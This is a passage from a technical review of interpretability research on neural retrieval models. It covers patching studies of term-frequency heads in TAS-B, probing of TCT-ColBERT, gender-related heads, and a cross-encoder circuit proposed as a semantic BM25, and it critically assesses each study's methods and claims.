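The two copies must line up token by token because patching works by position. If the filler had been at the start of the passage, every later word would sit one place further along than in the other copy, and a patch at the position of "snowfall" would bring in the vector of a neighbouring word. The copies would then differ at almost every position instead of at one token. Patching before the first layer can reveal this error, because in a correct pair only the injected token has any effect there.

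With the filler placed correctly, the effect moved towards the injected word. The existing occurrences still had some influence when the word was injected at the end, but a word injected at the start recovered most of the score by itself. Van Marken and Petcu still see this difference as a sign that the first occurrence counts for more, although the misplaced filler largely caused the surprising result that had suggested the idea. The move to [CLS] in layers 4 and 5 remained after the correction.

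Three of the heads, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3, still stood out, but head 3.8 did not. Van Marken and Petcu present this as a more precise localisation of the same mechanism. That is fair but incomplete, because the loss of head 3.8 also removes half of the evidence for a separate group of composition heads. The remaining member of that group, 2.3, is hard to characterise. Chen and colleagues say it attends to the separator. Van Marken and Petcu say in their text that it attends to [CLS], but they mention the separator tokens in their figure caption.

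The bigger problem for the original interpretation is that the same three heads lowered the score when the extra word came first. The passage contains "snowfall" equally often whether the extra occurrence is at the start or the end, so if the heads encoded only the count, their effect should have the same sign in both cases. They seem to encode a mixture of repetition and position, and some other part of TAS-B must raise the score when the extra word comes first.

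Van Marken and Petcu dropped the replacement test. They counted 1,837 replacements in 1,029 passages, about 10 per cent of the set. In the other 90 per cent, the selected word never occurred, so the original and "altered" passages were identical and the score gap in the denominator of the patching effect was zero. Chen and colleagues had found no important heads in this test and considered this compatible with their amplification account. With so few real pairs, this result is not evidence for or against that account.

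### Diminishing returns

Van Marken and Petcu also tested TFC2, the axiom of diminishing returns. Their baseline passage ends with $K$ copies of the query word and a filler, and the perturbed passage ends with $K+1$ copies. They tested every $K$ from 1 to 10, with the same queries and words as before. Preliminary runs went up to $K = 50$, but beyond 10 the score rose by less than half a per cent.

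At $K=1$, the additional copy lowered TAS-B's score in about 8 per cent of the pairs, much as in the TFC1 test. As $K$ increased, the share grew roughly logarithmically to about 39 per cent and then levelled off. The results section gives this figure for $K=10$ and the discussion for $K=50$, so the plateau presumably covers both. TAS-B thus breaks TFC1 in a substantial minority of cases once a word is repeated often, even on queries chosen because their scores respond strongly to the word. Van Marken and Petcu removed all these pairs before patching, since TFC2 presupposes TFC1, so their account of the mechanism covers only the passages on which TAS-B obeys TFC1.

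Four heads stood out in what remained. Heads 1.0 and 1.9 strongly lowered the score for passages at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, while 0.9 and 1.6 mostly raised it. The two heads in each pair behaved very similarly, so they may be redundant. An appealing interpretation is that 0.9 and 1.6 raise the score for repetition, while 1.0 and 1.9 limit that increase.

The evidence that the heads implement TFC2 is weaker. Van Marken and Petcu took the absolute size of each pair's average effect on the top-ranked passages and fitted a curve of the form $a\log K+b$ for values of $K$ up to 5:

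| Heads | Direction of the effect | $a$ | $b$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.9 | Lowers the score | 6.47 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 and 1.6 | Mostly raises it | 2.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

They then prove that a logarithm grows more slowly than a straight line, which is true of every logarithm and doesn't depend on TAS-B. A two-parameter curve also fits five points easily, and the values fluctuate above $K=5$.

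Under TFC2, the gain from one more copy of a query term should shrink as $K$ rises, but the fitted effects grow. Each effect is the change in score from patching divided by the score gap, so it can grow just because the gap shrinks. If patching a head changes the score by 0.2 at every $K$ while the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the effect rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the head's contribution stays the same. Van Marken and Petcu note that the shrinking gap makes the numbers unstable. Plotting the change in score without dividing by the gap would show whether the heads' contribution levels off.

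The results by token class have a similar weakness. The injected tokens lost importance as $K$ grew, and from $K=5$ only the other query words, such as "average" and "NYC", still mattered. Van Marken and Petcu conclude that TAS-B relies less on an overused word and more on the rest of the query. This may be right, but $K$ of the $K+1$ injected positions hold the same word in both copies, so before the first layer only the last position can have any effect. The average over the whole class would therefore fall from 1/2 of that position's effect at $K=1$ to 1/6 at $K=5$ in any ranker.

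### A second reproduction, with Spanish, Chinese and longer passages

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, also re-examined TAS-B. They found too little detail in the original article to rebuild the dataset, so they used the finished version supplied by its creators. With the word at the end, they obtained the same four heads, including 3.8. They do not discuss the misplaced filler. If their materials contained it, head 3.8 would have reappeared for the same reason as before, so this result doesn't establish whether there are three heads or four. The two reproductions are also not fully independent, since Petcu worked on both.

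Savolainen and colleagues also saw effects close to zero for most heads when the injected word came first, and the three heads with the lowest values all belonged to the original four. The original article had not reported this test. Savolainen and colleagues' patterns over token positions were close to the original ones, but they also saw a stronger effect at the injected word and less evidence that information is stored at the first occurrence.

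Their first extension used Spanish and Chinese passages from mMARCO, a multilingual version of MS MARCO. They selected the 100 queries with the largest relative score change in each language and again patched in an extra query word. The effect started at the injected word and moved to [CLS] in the later layers, much as in English, but no attention head stood out, wherever the word was placed.

Savolainen and colleagues conclude that the location of term frequency generalises across languages. Part of that pattern is guaranteed, because the effect has to begin at the injected word and end at [CLS] in any language. The original finding about attention heads was not guaranteed, and it did not hold in the other languages. Savolainen and colleagues suggest that TAS-B, which was pre-trained in English, never developed clear attention patterns for other languages. The test therefore provides little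 evidence about whether a multilingual bi-encoder would have such heads.

The second extension concerned LNC1, the axiom that adding a word that is not in the query should never raise the score. The researchers cite earlier work in which BM25 satisfied this axiom almost perfectly and TAS-B often broke it, and they saw the same behaviour. The score did not reliably fall when they added one filler word or one "guantanamo", a word that appears nowhere in their queries or passages. Finally, they doubled the length of each passage with copies of "guantanamo" and compared it with a version that had padding tokens, which the ranker ignores, in the same positions.

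Patching had an effect only at [CLS] in the later layers. With the extra tokens at the end, almost all heads had a small positive value, meaning that patching them lowered the score towards that of the longer passage. With the tokens at the start, two heads stood out in each direction, though far less than the term-frequency heads had. Savolainen and colleagues take this to mean that TAS-B encodes document length in [CLS]. But adding fifty copies of an unrelated word changes a passage's topic as well as its length, and a ranker sensitive only to topic would also lower the score. The lack of an effect at the injected tokens is unsurprising, because they patched one position at a time and so brought in only one of the fifty tokens with each patch.

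Savolainen and colleagues warn that the patching ratio assumes the perturbation moves the score in the expected direction. If the baseline scores 10, the perturbed passage 9 and the patched run 9.5, the effect is $(-0.5)/(-1)=0.5$, the same value as for a patch that closes half of an upward gap. An average over both kinds of pairs mixes increases with decreases, so they recommend choosing queries and passages on which the ranker follows the axiom. As in van Marken and Petcu's work on TFC2, the results then no longer describe the cases in which the ranker doesn't follow it.

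### What TCT-ColBERT encodes and what it uses

All these experiments use one model and nearly the same queries. *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders* (Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand, 2024) used a different method to study another bi-encoder, TCT-ColBERT. This model has twelve layers and compares one query vector with one passage vector by their dot product, so it is not a late-interaction model, despite its name. The study tested which of six properties the model's layers encode and whether retrieval gets worse when each property is removed.

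Two of the properties concern word matching: the BM25 score of the query and passage, and *term importance*, a weight that compares how often a term appears in relevant and non-relevant texts. The others are semantic similarity, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and question type, such as whether the query asks for a person or a number. Most of the training data came from 60,000 MS MARCO query-passage pairs, with labels generated by other software. The question-type data came from an existing set of 5,453 questions.

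For properties with a numerical label, they removed the information with a single projection. If $x_i$ is the vector for example $i$ and $y_i$ its label, both measured from their averages, then $c=\sum_i y_i x_i$ is the direction in which the vectors vary with the label. The projection takes that direction out of every vector $h$:

$$h'=h-\frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

If $c=(1,0)$ and $h=(3,4)$, removing the direction $c$ from $h$ leaves $(0,4)$. Afterwards, no linear probe can do better on those examples than guessing the average label. Categorical properties needed an iterative version of the method, which can remove several directions. One direction was enough for coreference and four were enough for question type. For named entities, Wallat and colleagues stopped at eight directions, although some of the information remained, because removing more would have damaged the vectors generally.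 As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Wallat and colleagues applied each projection at one layer, let the later layers compute as usual and measured ranking quality on TREC Deep Learning queries. The table gives the layer where a linear probe did best and the layer where removal hurt retrieval most. For comparison, the last column gives the best layer in an earlier probing study of rerankers.

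| Property | Best layer for the probe | Removal hurts most at | Best layer in rerankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 score | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Term importance | 7 | 9 | – |
| Semantic similarity | 8 | No substantial effect | 4 |
| Named entities | 4 | Many layers | 4 |
| Coreference | 4 | No substantial effect | 6 |
| Question type | 10 | 10 | – |

Semantic similarity shows why the second step is needed. A probe could recover it, especially around layer 8, yet removing it did no substantial harm. Removing almost any property from the last layer had little effect, while removing it a few layers earlier had a larger effect. By the last layer, TCT-ColBERT has apparently combined the information into some other form. Wallat and colleagues connect this with TAS-B, where term-frequency information reaches [CLS] shortly before the end of the model.

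Wallat and colleagues also suggest why the matching properties peak later in bi-encoders than in rerankers. A cross-encoder reranker can compare the two texts in any layer, while a bi-encoder has to preserve what it needs until the final dot product. This explanation fits BM25 and semantic similarity, but not named entities, which peak at the same layer in both, or coreference, which peaks earlier in TCT-ColBERT. However, the coreference tests differed, because the reranker data linked a mention in the query to one in the passage, whereas Wallat and colleagues could only use links within the passage.

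The claim that TCT-ColBERT relies on lexical rather than semantic matching needs more caution than they give it. Their probe receives the average of the query vector $q$ and the passage vector $p$. A linear probe therefore computes

$$w\cdot\frac{q+p}{2}+b=\frac{w\cdot q}{2}+\frac{w\cdot p}{2}+b$$

The passage adds the same amount to the probe's prediction whatever the query is, so a snowfall passage would raise the predicted BM25 score as much for a question about tax law as for one about snow. The probe can still predict BM25 scores to some extent, because long queries with rare words tend to score higher, but it can't detect whether the query and passage share words. Removing the direction it uses shows that TCT-ColBERT relies on something correlated with BM25 scores, perhaps the rarity of the words in each text. Semantic matching also depends on both texts together, so the lack of an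 effect for semantic similarity is weak evidence about it. Wallat and colleagues call for more work on this result.

### Late heads in five bi-encoders

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff come closest to a cross-model replication for bi-encoders, although they study gender rather than term frequency. In all five of their models, many documents scored about the same whether their wording was neutral, male or female. Where the scores differed, male and female wording tended to score below neutral, and female tended to score lowest.

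Three of the models, including TAS-B, use the final [CLS] vector as the text's vector. The other two use *mean pooling*, which averages the final vectors of all the tokens. In activation patching on a [CLS] model, the effect faded at the gendered word in the later layers and grew at [CLS]. In a mean-pooled model, it stayed at the gendered word throughout, and patching the attention output had almost no effect. With mean pooling, information doesn't need to move from the gendered word to another token, because each word's final vector already counts towards the average.

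Path patching nevertheless found late heads in both kinds of model. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff list the following routes between heads in their appendix, here with the largest effect over the three comparisons (male with female, male with neutral, female with neutral):

| Model | Pooling | Last-layer head | Heads that feed it | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | [CLS] | 5.3 | 4.1, 4.10 | 0.08 |
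| | | 5.11 | 4.1, 4.5, 4.10 | 0.03 |
| DistilBERT (multi-qa) | [CLS] | 5.3 | 4.1, 4.5, 4.10 | 0.07 |
| | | 5.11 | 4.1, 4.5 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT (MS MARCO) | Mean | 5.3 | 4.1, 4.5, 4.10 | 0.02 |
| | | 5.11 | 4.1, 4.5 | 0.03 |
| BERT (MS MARCO) | Mean | 11.3 | 10.6 | 0.04 |
| | | 11.11 | 10.6 | 0.03 |
| MiniLM (multi-qa) | [CLS] | 5.11 | 4.3 | 0.05 |

The first three models share the same five heads, despite different pooling and training data. TAS-B is a DistilBERT model, so all three started from related weights, which makes their agreement less impressive than agreement between unrelated networks. BERT also has heads 3 and 11 in its last layer, though a different head feeds them. In MiniLM, the direct effects on the final stream are smaller and spread over more heads, and the only route between heads that passed the threshold runs from 4.3 to 5.11. Heads in the last two layers carry the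 difference to the output in all five models, but the particular heads recur only within the BERT and DistilBERT family.

The claim that these heads also carry a term-matching signal rests partly on their attention patterns. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff measured attention from [CLS] in one model and from the gendered words in another. In both models, query words received more attention in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. They compare the heads with the relevance scoring heads of a cross-encoder, which also gather several signals. In a bi-encoder, though, the heads have no query to match the document against. "Nurse" is likely to be a central word in a relevant document about nursing careers, so a head that attends to central words would show the same pattern. That would still help the ranker match terms, because it gives more weight to the words a query is likely to contain.

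The researchers also tried to change the scores by *steering*. They took the average difference between the internal values for two gender versions, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added it while the model ran. At the last-layer heads, the multiplier's sign determined whether the scores favoured the female or male versions, which supports a causal role for these heads. At the embedding of the gendered word, both signs shrank the difference between versions. Adding a large vector to both "men" and "women" may obscure what distinguishes them, and Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff say they can't rule out that the shrinkage is just noise. They also warn that steering the late heads could disturb term matching.

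Both lines of work examine TAS-B but identify different heads. The term-frequency search found heads in layers 0 to 2, and Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff explicitly reported no individually important heads in the last two layers, which is where the gender search found its heads. The results need not conflict, since the term-frequency search measured each head's total effect and the gender search began with direct effects on the output. In a [CLS] model, a signal that an early head writes at the word "snowfall" can reach the score only if a later head moves it to [CLS], and heads 5.3 and 5.11 are obvious candidates. Path patching from heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 to those two heads, with the corrected term-frequency pairs, would directly test whether they move the signal.

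## Does a cross-encoder compute a form of BM25?

A cross-encoder can compare query words with passage words directly, so researchers can try to trace a match from the layer where it arises to the final score. *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025; earlier released as a preprint) does this for the twelve-layer MiniLM cross-encoder and concludes that the model implements a semantic variant of BM25. The paper assigns roles to 19 of the model's 144 attention heads and to one component of its embedding matrix. It gives good evidence that some heads match words and that the score depends on those heads, but weaker evidence that the model multiplies matches by IDF and corrects for length, as BM25 does.

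### One query from input to score

Lu and colleagues illustrate the circuit (the connected components that carry out the computation) with the query "Where is Wellesley" and the passage "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts."

In layers 0 to 8, each query word attends to identical or similar words in the passage through *matching heads*. For example, "Wellesley" in the query attends strongly to "Wellesley" in the passage and weakly to "college". A query word's total attention to the passage in one of these heads is its *matching score*, which serves as a soft term frequency. In layers 8 and 9, two *query contextualisation heads* spread the signal within the query, so that "where" and "is" also carry part of the signal for "Wellesley". In layer 10, [CLS] attends to the query words through four *relevance scoring heads* and collects their signals for the classifier, mostly giving more weight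 to rarer words.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role | Counterpart in BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | One in each of layers 0 to 4 (0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1, 4.9), two each in layers 5 and 6 (5.7, 5.9, 6.3, 6.5), one in layer 7 (7.9) and three in layer 8 (8.0, 8.1, 8.8) | Link query words to identical or similar passage words | Term frequency, saturation and length |
| Query contextualisation | 8.10, 9.11 | Spread the signal of rarer query words over the query | None |
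| Relevance scoring | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | Collect the signals at [CLS], weighted by IDF | The weighted sum |

In the example, "Where", "is" and "Wellesley" have IDF values of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.69, and their average matching scores over three heads are 0.49, 1.00 and 1.27. Multiplying each IDF value by its matching score and adding the results gives about $0.03+0.02+0.88=0.93$, nearly all of it from "Wellesley". The numbers are only illustrative. A token's attention weights in one head sum to 1, so a real matching score can't reach 1.27.

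### Matching heads

If a head matches similar words, its attention from a query token to a passage token should rise with their similarity. Lu and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between the two tokens' vectors in the cross-encoder's embedding matrix. The correlation between similarity and attention averaged 0.50 in the 13 matching heads and 0.13 in the others. The difference is clear, but a correlation of 0.50 leaves three quarters of the variation in attention unexplained.

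Mean ablation shows that the score depends on these heads. On passages with an extra query word, the average logit fell from 5.1 to −4.4, equivalent to the predicted probability of relevance falling from 0.99 to 0.01. On passages with an extra related word, it fell from −2.0 to −4.6. The two averages end up close together, as expected if ablation removes nearly all evidence of a match. However, Lu and colleagues don't report ablating 13 other heads for comparison. They also measured each passage's whole score, so the drop doesn't show how much of the added word's effect passes through these heads.

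Lu and colleagues used path patching on 100 pairs to find where the matching heads get their input. The preprint covered only the three most important heads, 7.9, 4.9 and 2.1, for lack of time, while the published version shows results for ten. The token embeddings had the largest direct influence, and earlier attention and feed-forward layers had little, so they conclude that the matching signal originates in these heads. This would also mean that the heads compare words largely without regard to context. They would match "bank" in a query about rivers with "bank" in a passage about loans, and later layers would have to correct the mistake. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) found matching heads in another cross-encoder, MonoBERT, and linked their behaviour to attention weights that favour similar tokens across the two texts.

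### Saturation and length

BM25 adds less to a document's score for each additional occurrence of a query word, and less for any occurrence in a longer document. Lu and colleagues looked for both effects in the attention of the matching heads.

To test for saturation, they used the TFC2 passages, in which a query word replaces a pronoun in one sentence after another. In most matching heads, attention to the word rose sharply at its first occurrence and only slightly afterwards. Because it kept rising, they argue that the heads encode a graded count of the word's occurrences, not only its presence.

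This pattern is what BM25 would lead one to expect, but it also follows from the way attention works. To make its weights sum to 1, a head divides each token's raw weight by the total. Suppose each of $c$ matching words has raw weight $a$, and all the other tokens together have raw weight $R$. The matching words then receive the share

$$\frac{ca}{ca+R}=\frac{c}{c+R/a}$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is BM25's term-frequency fraction for a document of average length, with $R/a$ in place of $k_1$. If $R/a$ is 1.2, the shares for one, two and three occurrences are 0.45, 0.63 and 0.71. Dividing each by the first gives 1.00, 1.38 and 1.57, the same values as BM25 with $k_1=1.2$. Any head that attends to matching words will therefore show saturation unless its weights change as the word is repeated. The plateau is consistent with the circuit, but it isn't separate evidence that the ranker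 learned to discount repetition during training.

By the same formula, adding irrelevant text should lower the matching words' share, because every added token increases $R$. The main text of the published paper states that attention does fall as irrelevant sentences are added. But the appendix, which plots the results, reports that attention rises for both the matching word and unrelated words, even as the relevance score falls.

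Lu and colleagues answer that the attention values mix soft term frequency, saturation and length, and that the ranker has learned to separate these signals, but they don't identify a component that does so. If the matching heads' attention rises with length while the score falls, some later part of the network must reverse the effect, and that part would be the one correcting for length. The rise also needs an explanation, since adding tokens can't increase the existing tokens' share of attention unless the underlying weights change. It may come from such a change or from the way the researchers normalised their sums. Until someone settles this, the evidence that the matching heads contain a counterpart to BM25's length correction is poor.

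### From the query words to [CLS]

Lu and colleagues found the relevance scoring heads by path patching to the logit, using 2,000 random pairs from the TFC1 and STMC1 sets. Across all heads, a head's effect for an extra query word correlated at 0.99 with its effect for an extra related word. The ranker thus uses nearly the same heads to pass exact and semantic matches to the score. The four scoring heads had larger effects for exact matches, which suggests that an exact match counts for more than a semantic match.

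In these heads, [CLS] attends selectively to the query words. Lu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.67 between this attention and IDF, but one of the four heads is much lower than the rest. Their preprint gives 0.88 for head 10.1, 0.80 for 10.7, 0.78 for 10.4 and 0.21 for 10.10. They describe 10.10 as focusing on low-IDF words and illustrate this with one query. A head that generally did so would have a negative correlation, so the example may not be typical. The other three heads fit the account of IDF weighting well, but the role of 10.10 is unclear.

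Lu and colleagues next traced which earlier heads affect the scoring heads' value vectors. They found the matching heads and the query contextualisation heads, 8.10 and 9.11. In the query contextualisation heads, all the query tokens attend mainly to one or two rarer query words, and this attention correlates with IDF (0.78 in 8.10, 0.83 in 9.11). Path patching confirmed that both heads receive the signal from the matching heads. The researchers did not ablate the two heads separately and leave a closer study to future work.

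These two heads depart most clearly from BM25, which scores each query word independently and sums the scores. If "where" already carries part of the signal for "Wellesley" when [CLS] reads it, the scoring heads are not summing independent contributions. IDF would also influence the result twice, once when the query words exchange information and again when [CLS] collects it.

BM25 also keeps term frequency and IDF separate until it multiplies them. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues test whether the ranker does too. The matching scores correlate only weakly (0.143) with the IDF component of the embedding matrix. Path patching from the matching heads to the scoring heads' *query vectors* also changed the score very little, so the researchers conclude that the scoring heads don't get their IDF information from the matching heads.

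How strongly one token attends to another depends on a query vector computed at the token that attends (the name is unrelated to the search query) and a *key vector* computed at the token it attends to. When [CLS] attends to "Wellesley", the key vector is computed at "Wellesley", where the matching heads have written their signal. The patching test changed only the query vectors, so it can't show whether this signal also makes [CLS] attend more strongly to the word. If it does, the scoring heads weight a word by how well it matches as well as by how rare it is. Path patching to the key vectors would test this.

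### IDF in the embedding matrix

A ranker processes one query and one passage at a time, so it can't count how many documents contain a word, and any information it has about IDF must come from training. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, looked for this information with linear probes. They calculated IDF from the 3.2 million documents in MS MARCO's document collection and trained each probe to predict a query token's IDF from the token's vector.

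The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.97 on BERT's input embeddings. The result was the same for ordinary BERT, which had no ranking training, and for two versions of ColBERT trained on MS MARCO. Random embeddings gave 0.04, while the older Word2Vec and GloVe embeddings gave 0.78 and 0.95. Language-model training is therefore enough to put this information in the embeddings, probably because it reveals which words are common.

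Ranking training changed the later layers. The probe's correlation fell with every layer, to 0.80 in the last layer of ordinary BERT but only to 0.82 and 0.90 in the two ColBERT models. In ordinary BERT, no last-layer head had a correlation above 0.08 between [CLS] attention and IDF. After ranking training, some heads reached 0.5, and the correlations of most others became more negative. Choi and colleagues caution that none of this shows that the rankers use IDF. When they tried to improve ranking by making the upper layers retain more IDF information, their simple methods failed.

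Lu and colleagues wanted causal evidence, and they began by finding a part of the embedding matrix that they could edit. The matrix $W_E$ has one row for each of 30,522 vocabulary tokens. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes it as a sum of simple layers:

$$W_E=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the embedding space, and $u_i$ holds one number per token, measuring how far that token's vector extends in that direction. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the layer's overall strength. Lu and colleagues call the $u$ vector with the largest singular value $U_0$. Its entries correlate with IDF at −0.71, so more common tokens tend to have higher values.

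$U_0$'s correlation of −0.71 with IDF accounts for only about half of the variation in IDF, so the paper oversimplifies when it treats $U_0$ as the ranker's IDF dictionary. The probes used every dimension of a token's vector and predicted IDF much better, although on a different model and on query tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Much of the IDF information in MiniLM's embeddings may therefore lie outside $U_0$.

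### The editing test

If the ranker gets a word's importance from $U_0$, changing the word's entry should change the score. For the query "computer science department number", Lu and colleagues wrote one document that repeats "computer" and another that repeats "science". They then edited the entry for "computer" by factors of up to 40. Raising the implied IDF of "computer" increased the "computer" document's score more than the "science" document's, and lowering it had the opposite effect. The trend held over most of the range, with small reversals.

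This is causal evidence that the score depends on the edited component. It is less certain that the component acts as an IDF weight, because the query and document vectors come from the same matrix and the edit changes "computer" in both texts. That could strengthen the match between them instead of changing how much the match counts toward the score.

The edits are also extreme. In the paper's illustration, an entry in $U_0$ changes from 0.16 to −1.6, but no real token can have a value outside the range −1 to 1, because the squares of the entries sum to 1. And a document of one repeated word is unlike what the ranker normally scores.

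Lu and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They repeated the edit and measured how strongly [CLS] attends to the edited word in head 10.1. The attention rose and fell in much the same way as the score, as expected if the edit changes the word's weight. But the edit causes both changes, and the change in attention may not cause the change in score. One could test this by editing the embedding while holding the attention of the scoring heads at its original values. If the score still changed by the same amount, the edit would be affecting it through something other than those heads' attention.

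A separate experiment used more natural passages, made by inserting offensive words into ordinary ones. The researchers selected 17,537 cases in which the insertion significantly raised the score. When they reduced the word's implied IDF, the altered passage fell below the original in 80 per cent of cases. Ranking quality stayed at an nDCG of 0.986. They describe this as a drop of 1.39 per cent, so they evidently measured agreement with the unedited ranking, where a perfect score is 1. The result shows that the edit can work outside one-word documents. However, the example they give uses a factor of −1,200, which may simply make the word's vector meaningless to the ranker.

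They also adjusted the $U_0$ entries to match the word frequencies of NFCorpus, a nutrition dataset, before fine-tuning the ranker on it. This adjustment followed by full fine-tuning gave the best results, but they used only three random seeds and call the findings preliminary.

### Rebuilding the score

Lu and colleagues finally tested whether the parts they had found can predict the cross-encoder's scores. For a query of $N$ tokens, their formula has the form

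$$\hat{s}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\beta_i\,I_i+\gamma_i\,M_i+\delta_i\,I_i M_i\Big],\qquad I_i=-U_0(q_i),\qquad M_i=\sum_{k=1}^{13}\alpha_k M_{ik}$$

$I_i$ is the implied IDF of query token $q_i$. $M_{ik}$ is the token's total attention to the passage in matching head $k$, and $M_i$ combines the 13 heads. The product $I_iM_i$ corresponds to the product of IDF and term frequency in BM25. Linear regression fits the weights to the cross-encoder's scores.

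On the MS MARCO-based data, with queries of up to five tokens and a fifth of the data held out, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the real scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with tuned parameters. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the scores and BM25 for 18 per cent.

The researchers then used 12 datasets from BEIR, taking the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query. They grouped about 278,000 query-document pairs by query length and fitted a separate regression to each group, again holding out a fifth of the data. They used random features as a second baseline.

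| Scorer | Pearson correlation with the cross-encoder (median) | Rank correlation with the cross-encoder (median) | nDCG@10 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | – | – | 0.51 |
| Linear formula | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Random features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that the formula generalises to unseen datasets. Its form does, but they fitted new weights to the BEIR data, so they did not test whether the MS MARCO weights carry over. They report that the formula achieves 88.4 per cent of the cross-encoder's nDCG. Random features achieve 69 per cent, because there are only ten documents to rank and even a random order places some relevant ones near the top.

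BM25 has a higher nDCG than the formula and a slightly higher mean than the cross-encoder. The formula could still describe the cross-encoder well, since a good description should reproduce the model's mistakes too. But the result shows that the test covers few of the cases where a cross-encoder has an advantage. BM25 selected the candidates, so they would almost never have included passages without a query word, like the one about thirty inches of snow. The experiment therefore barely tested the semantic part of "semantic BM25".

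### What the linear fit can establish

The comparison with BM25 gives the formula an unfair advantage, because the formula uses attention weights from the model it is predicting, while BM25 uses only the words. The formula also has at least three fitted weights for each position in the query, whereas BM25 has two adjustable parameters in all. A more demanding baseline would fit the same regression to the attention of 13 heads outside the matching group. If those heads predicted the score nearly as well, the formula's fit would be little evidence about the circuit.

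A high correlation also doesn't show that the ranker multiplies IDF by term frequency. For words that occur once, twice or three times and have an IDF of 3, 5 or 7, the best weighted *sum* of count and IDF correlates at 0.97 with their product across the nine combinations. A ranker that only added the two could therefore look almost the same as one that multiplied them. Lu and colleagues don't report how well their regression does without the product term, the part that would distinguish BM25 from a simple sum.

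The formula also has no term for the exchange of information between query words, so it omits what heads 8.10 and 9.11 do. If it fits well without them, the heads may matter little for the overall score, or the separate weights for each query position may partly make up for their absence.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't fully reproduce the scores, and suggest that the rest may come from nonlinear computation, components they didn't study, or world knowledge acquired in pre-training. The feed-forward layers are an obvious candidate. Using path patching, the researchers found that these layers had little influence on the matching heads, but they did not trace what the layers do with the matching signal on its way to the score. Vast and colleagues later found important feed-forward neurons in the same model, as well as signs that the model relies on signals of non-relevance,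 which BM25 lacks.

The published experiments show that removing the matching heads does great damage, but they don't show that the circuit is enough by itself. A direct test would keep the 19 heads intact, replace the output of all the others with averages, and check whether the ranking is preserved. Both the preprint and the published version analyse only this one MiniLM cross-encoder, and Lu and colleagues leave generalisation to other neural rankers as a question for future work.

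## Do cross-encoders of different size and pre-training work in the same way?

Before Lu and colleagues traced their circuit in MiniLM, Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020) had proposed a coarser, staged account of another cross-encoder, MonoBERT, in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*. In their account, the model first processes the query and the document separately, then exchanges information between them, and finally bases its prediction on the resulting high-level representations. Vast and colleagues tested this account on three cross-encoders and found much the same sequence in all three, but the models differ in where they turn the evidence into a judgement of relevance.

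### Three models and ten datasets

*Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) introduced the original MonoBERT, a BERT-large model that Nogueira and Cho fine-tuned to classify passages as relevant or non-relevant from the [CLS] vector. They took the non-relevant passages from BM25's top 1,000 results. Vast and colleagues call this model MonoBERT-large and compare it with MiniLM, which has about a tenth as many parameters. As a control, they trained a third model, MonoBERT-base, with the same depth as MiniLM and the same pre-training as MonoBERT-large.

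| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Vector size | 384 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 33 million | 110 million | 340 million |
| Pre-training | Imitating a larger model's attention | Predicting hidden words and whether two sentences are consecutive | Same as MonoBERT-base |
| Fine-tuning loss | Uncertain, perhaps listwise | InfoNCE | Binary cross-entropy |
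| Mean nDCG@10, ten datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Differences in fine-tuning loss complicate the comparison. Binary cross-entropy treats each passage separately, InfoNCE compares a relevant passage with several non-relevant ones (here seven), and a listwise loss compares all the passages in a list. MonoBERT-base differs from MonoBERT-large in loss as well as size, and from MiniLM in vector size, pre-training and probably loss.

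The in-domain data are the four TREC Deep Learning sets from 2019 to 2022, with 226 queries in total. The six out-of-domain sets cover biomedicine (NFCorpus, TREC-Covid and BioASQ), finance (FiQA), news (Robust04) and general questions (Natural Questions). The three models rank about equally well, so ranking quality is unlikely to explain their internal differences.

In some experiments, the researchers distinguished two kinds of non-relevant passage. A *hard negative* is one that a search system retrieved, so it often shares words with the query. An *easy negative* is one drawn at random from the collection.

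### The stages that recur

Neuron integrated gradients (NIG) and the information-bottleneck masks showed a similar sequence of attention patterns in all three models. In the early and middle layers, query and document tokens attend to their own text and to each other. In later layers, most of the important attention carries information to the query tokens, for example at layers 8 and 9 in MiniLM and layers 9 and 10 in MonoBERT-base. In the last few layers, [CLS] gathers information, mainly from the query in MiniLM but from both texts in the two MonoBERT models.

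This changes Zhan and colleagues' first stage, because the texts start exchanging information while each is still being contextualised, that is, while its tokens are still absorbing information from the words around them. A cross-encoder can therefore compare words before their representations fully reflect the context. Vast and colleagues again list independent contextualisation as a separate first step when they discuss future work, but their own results favour an overlap between contextualisation and the exchange between texts.

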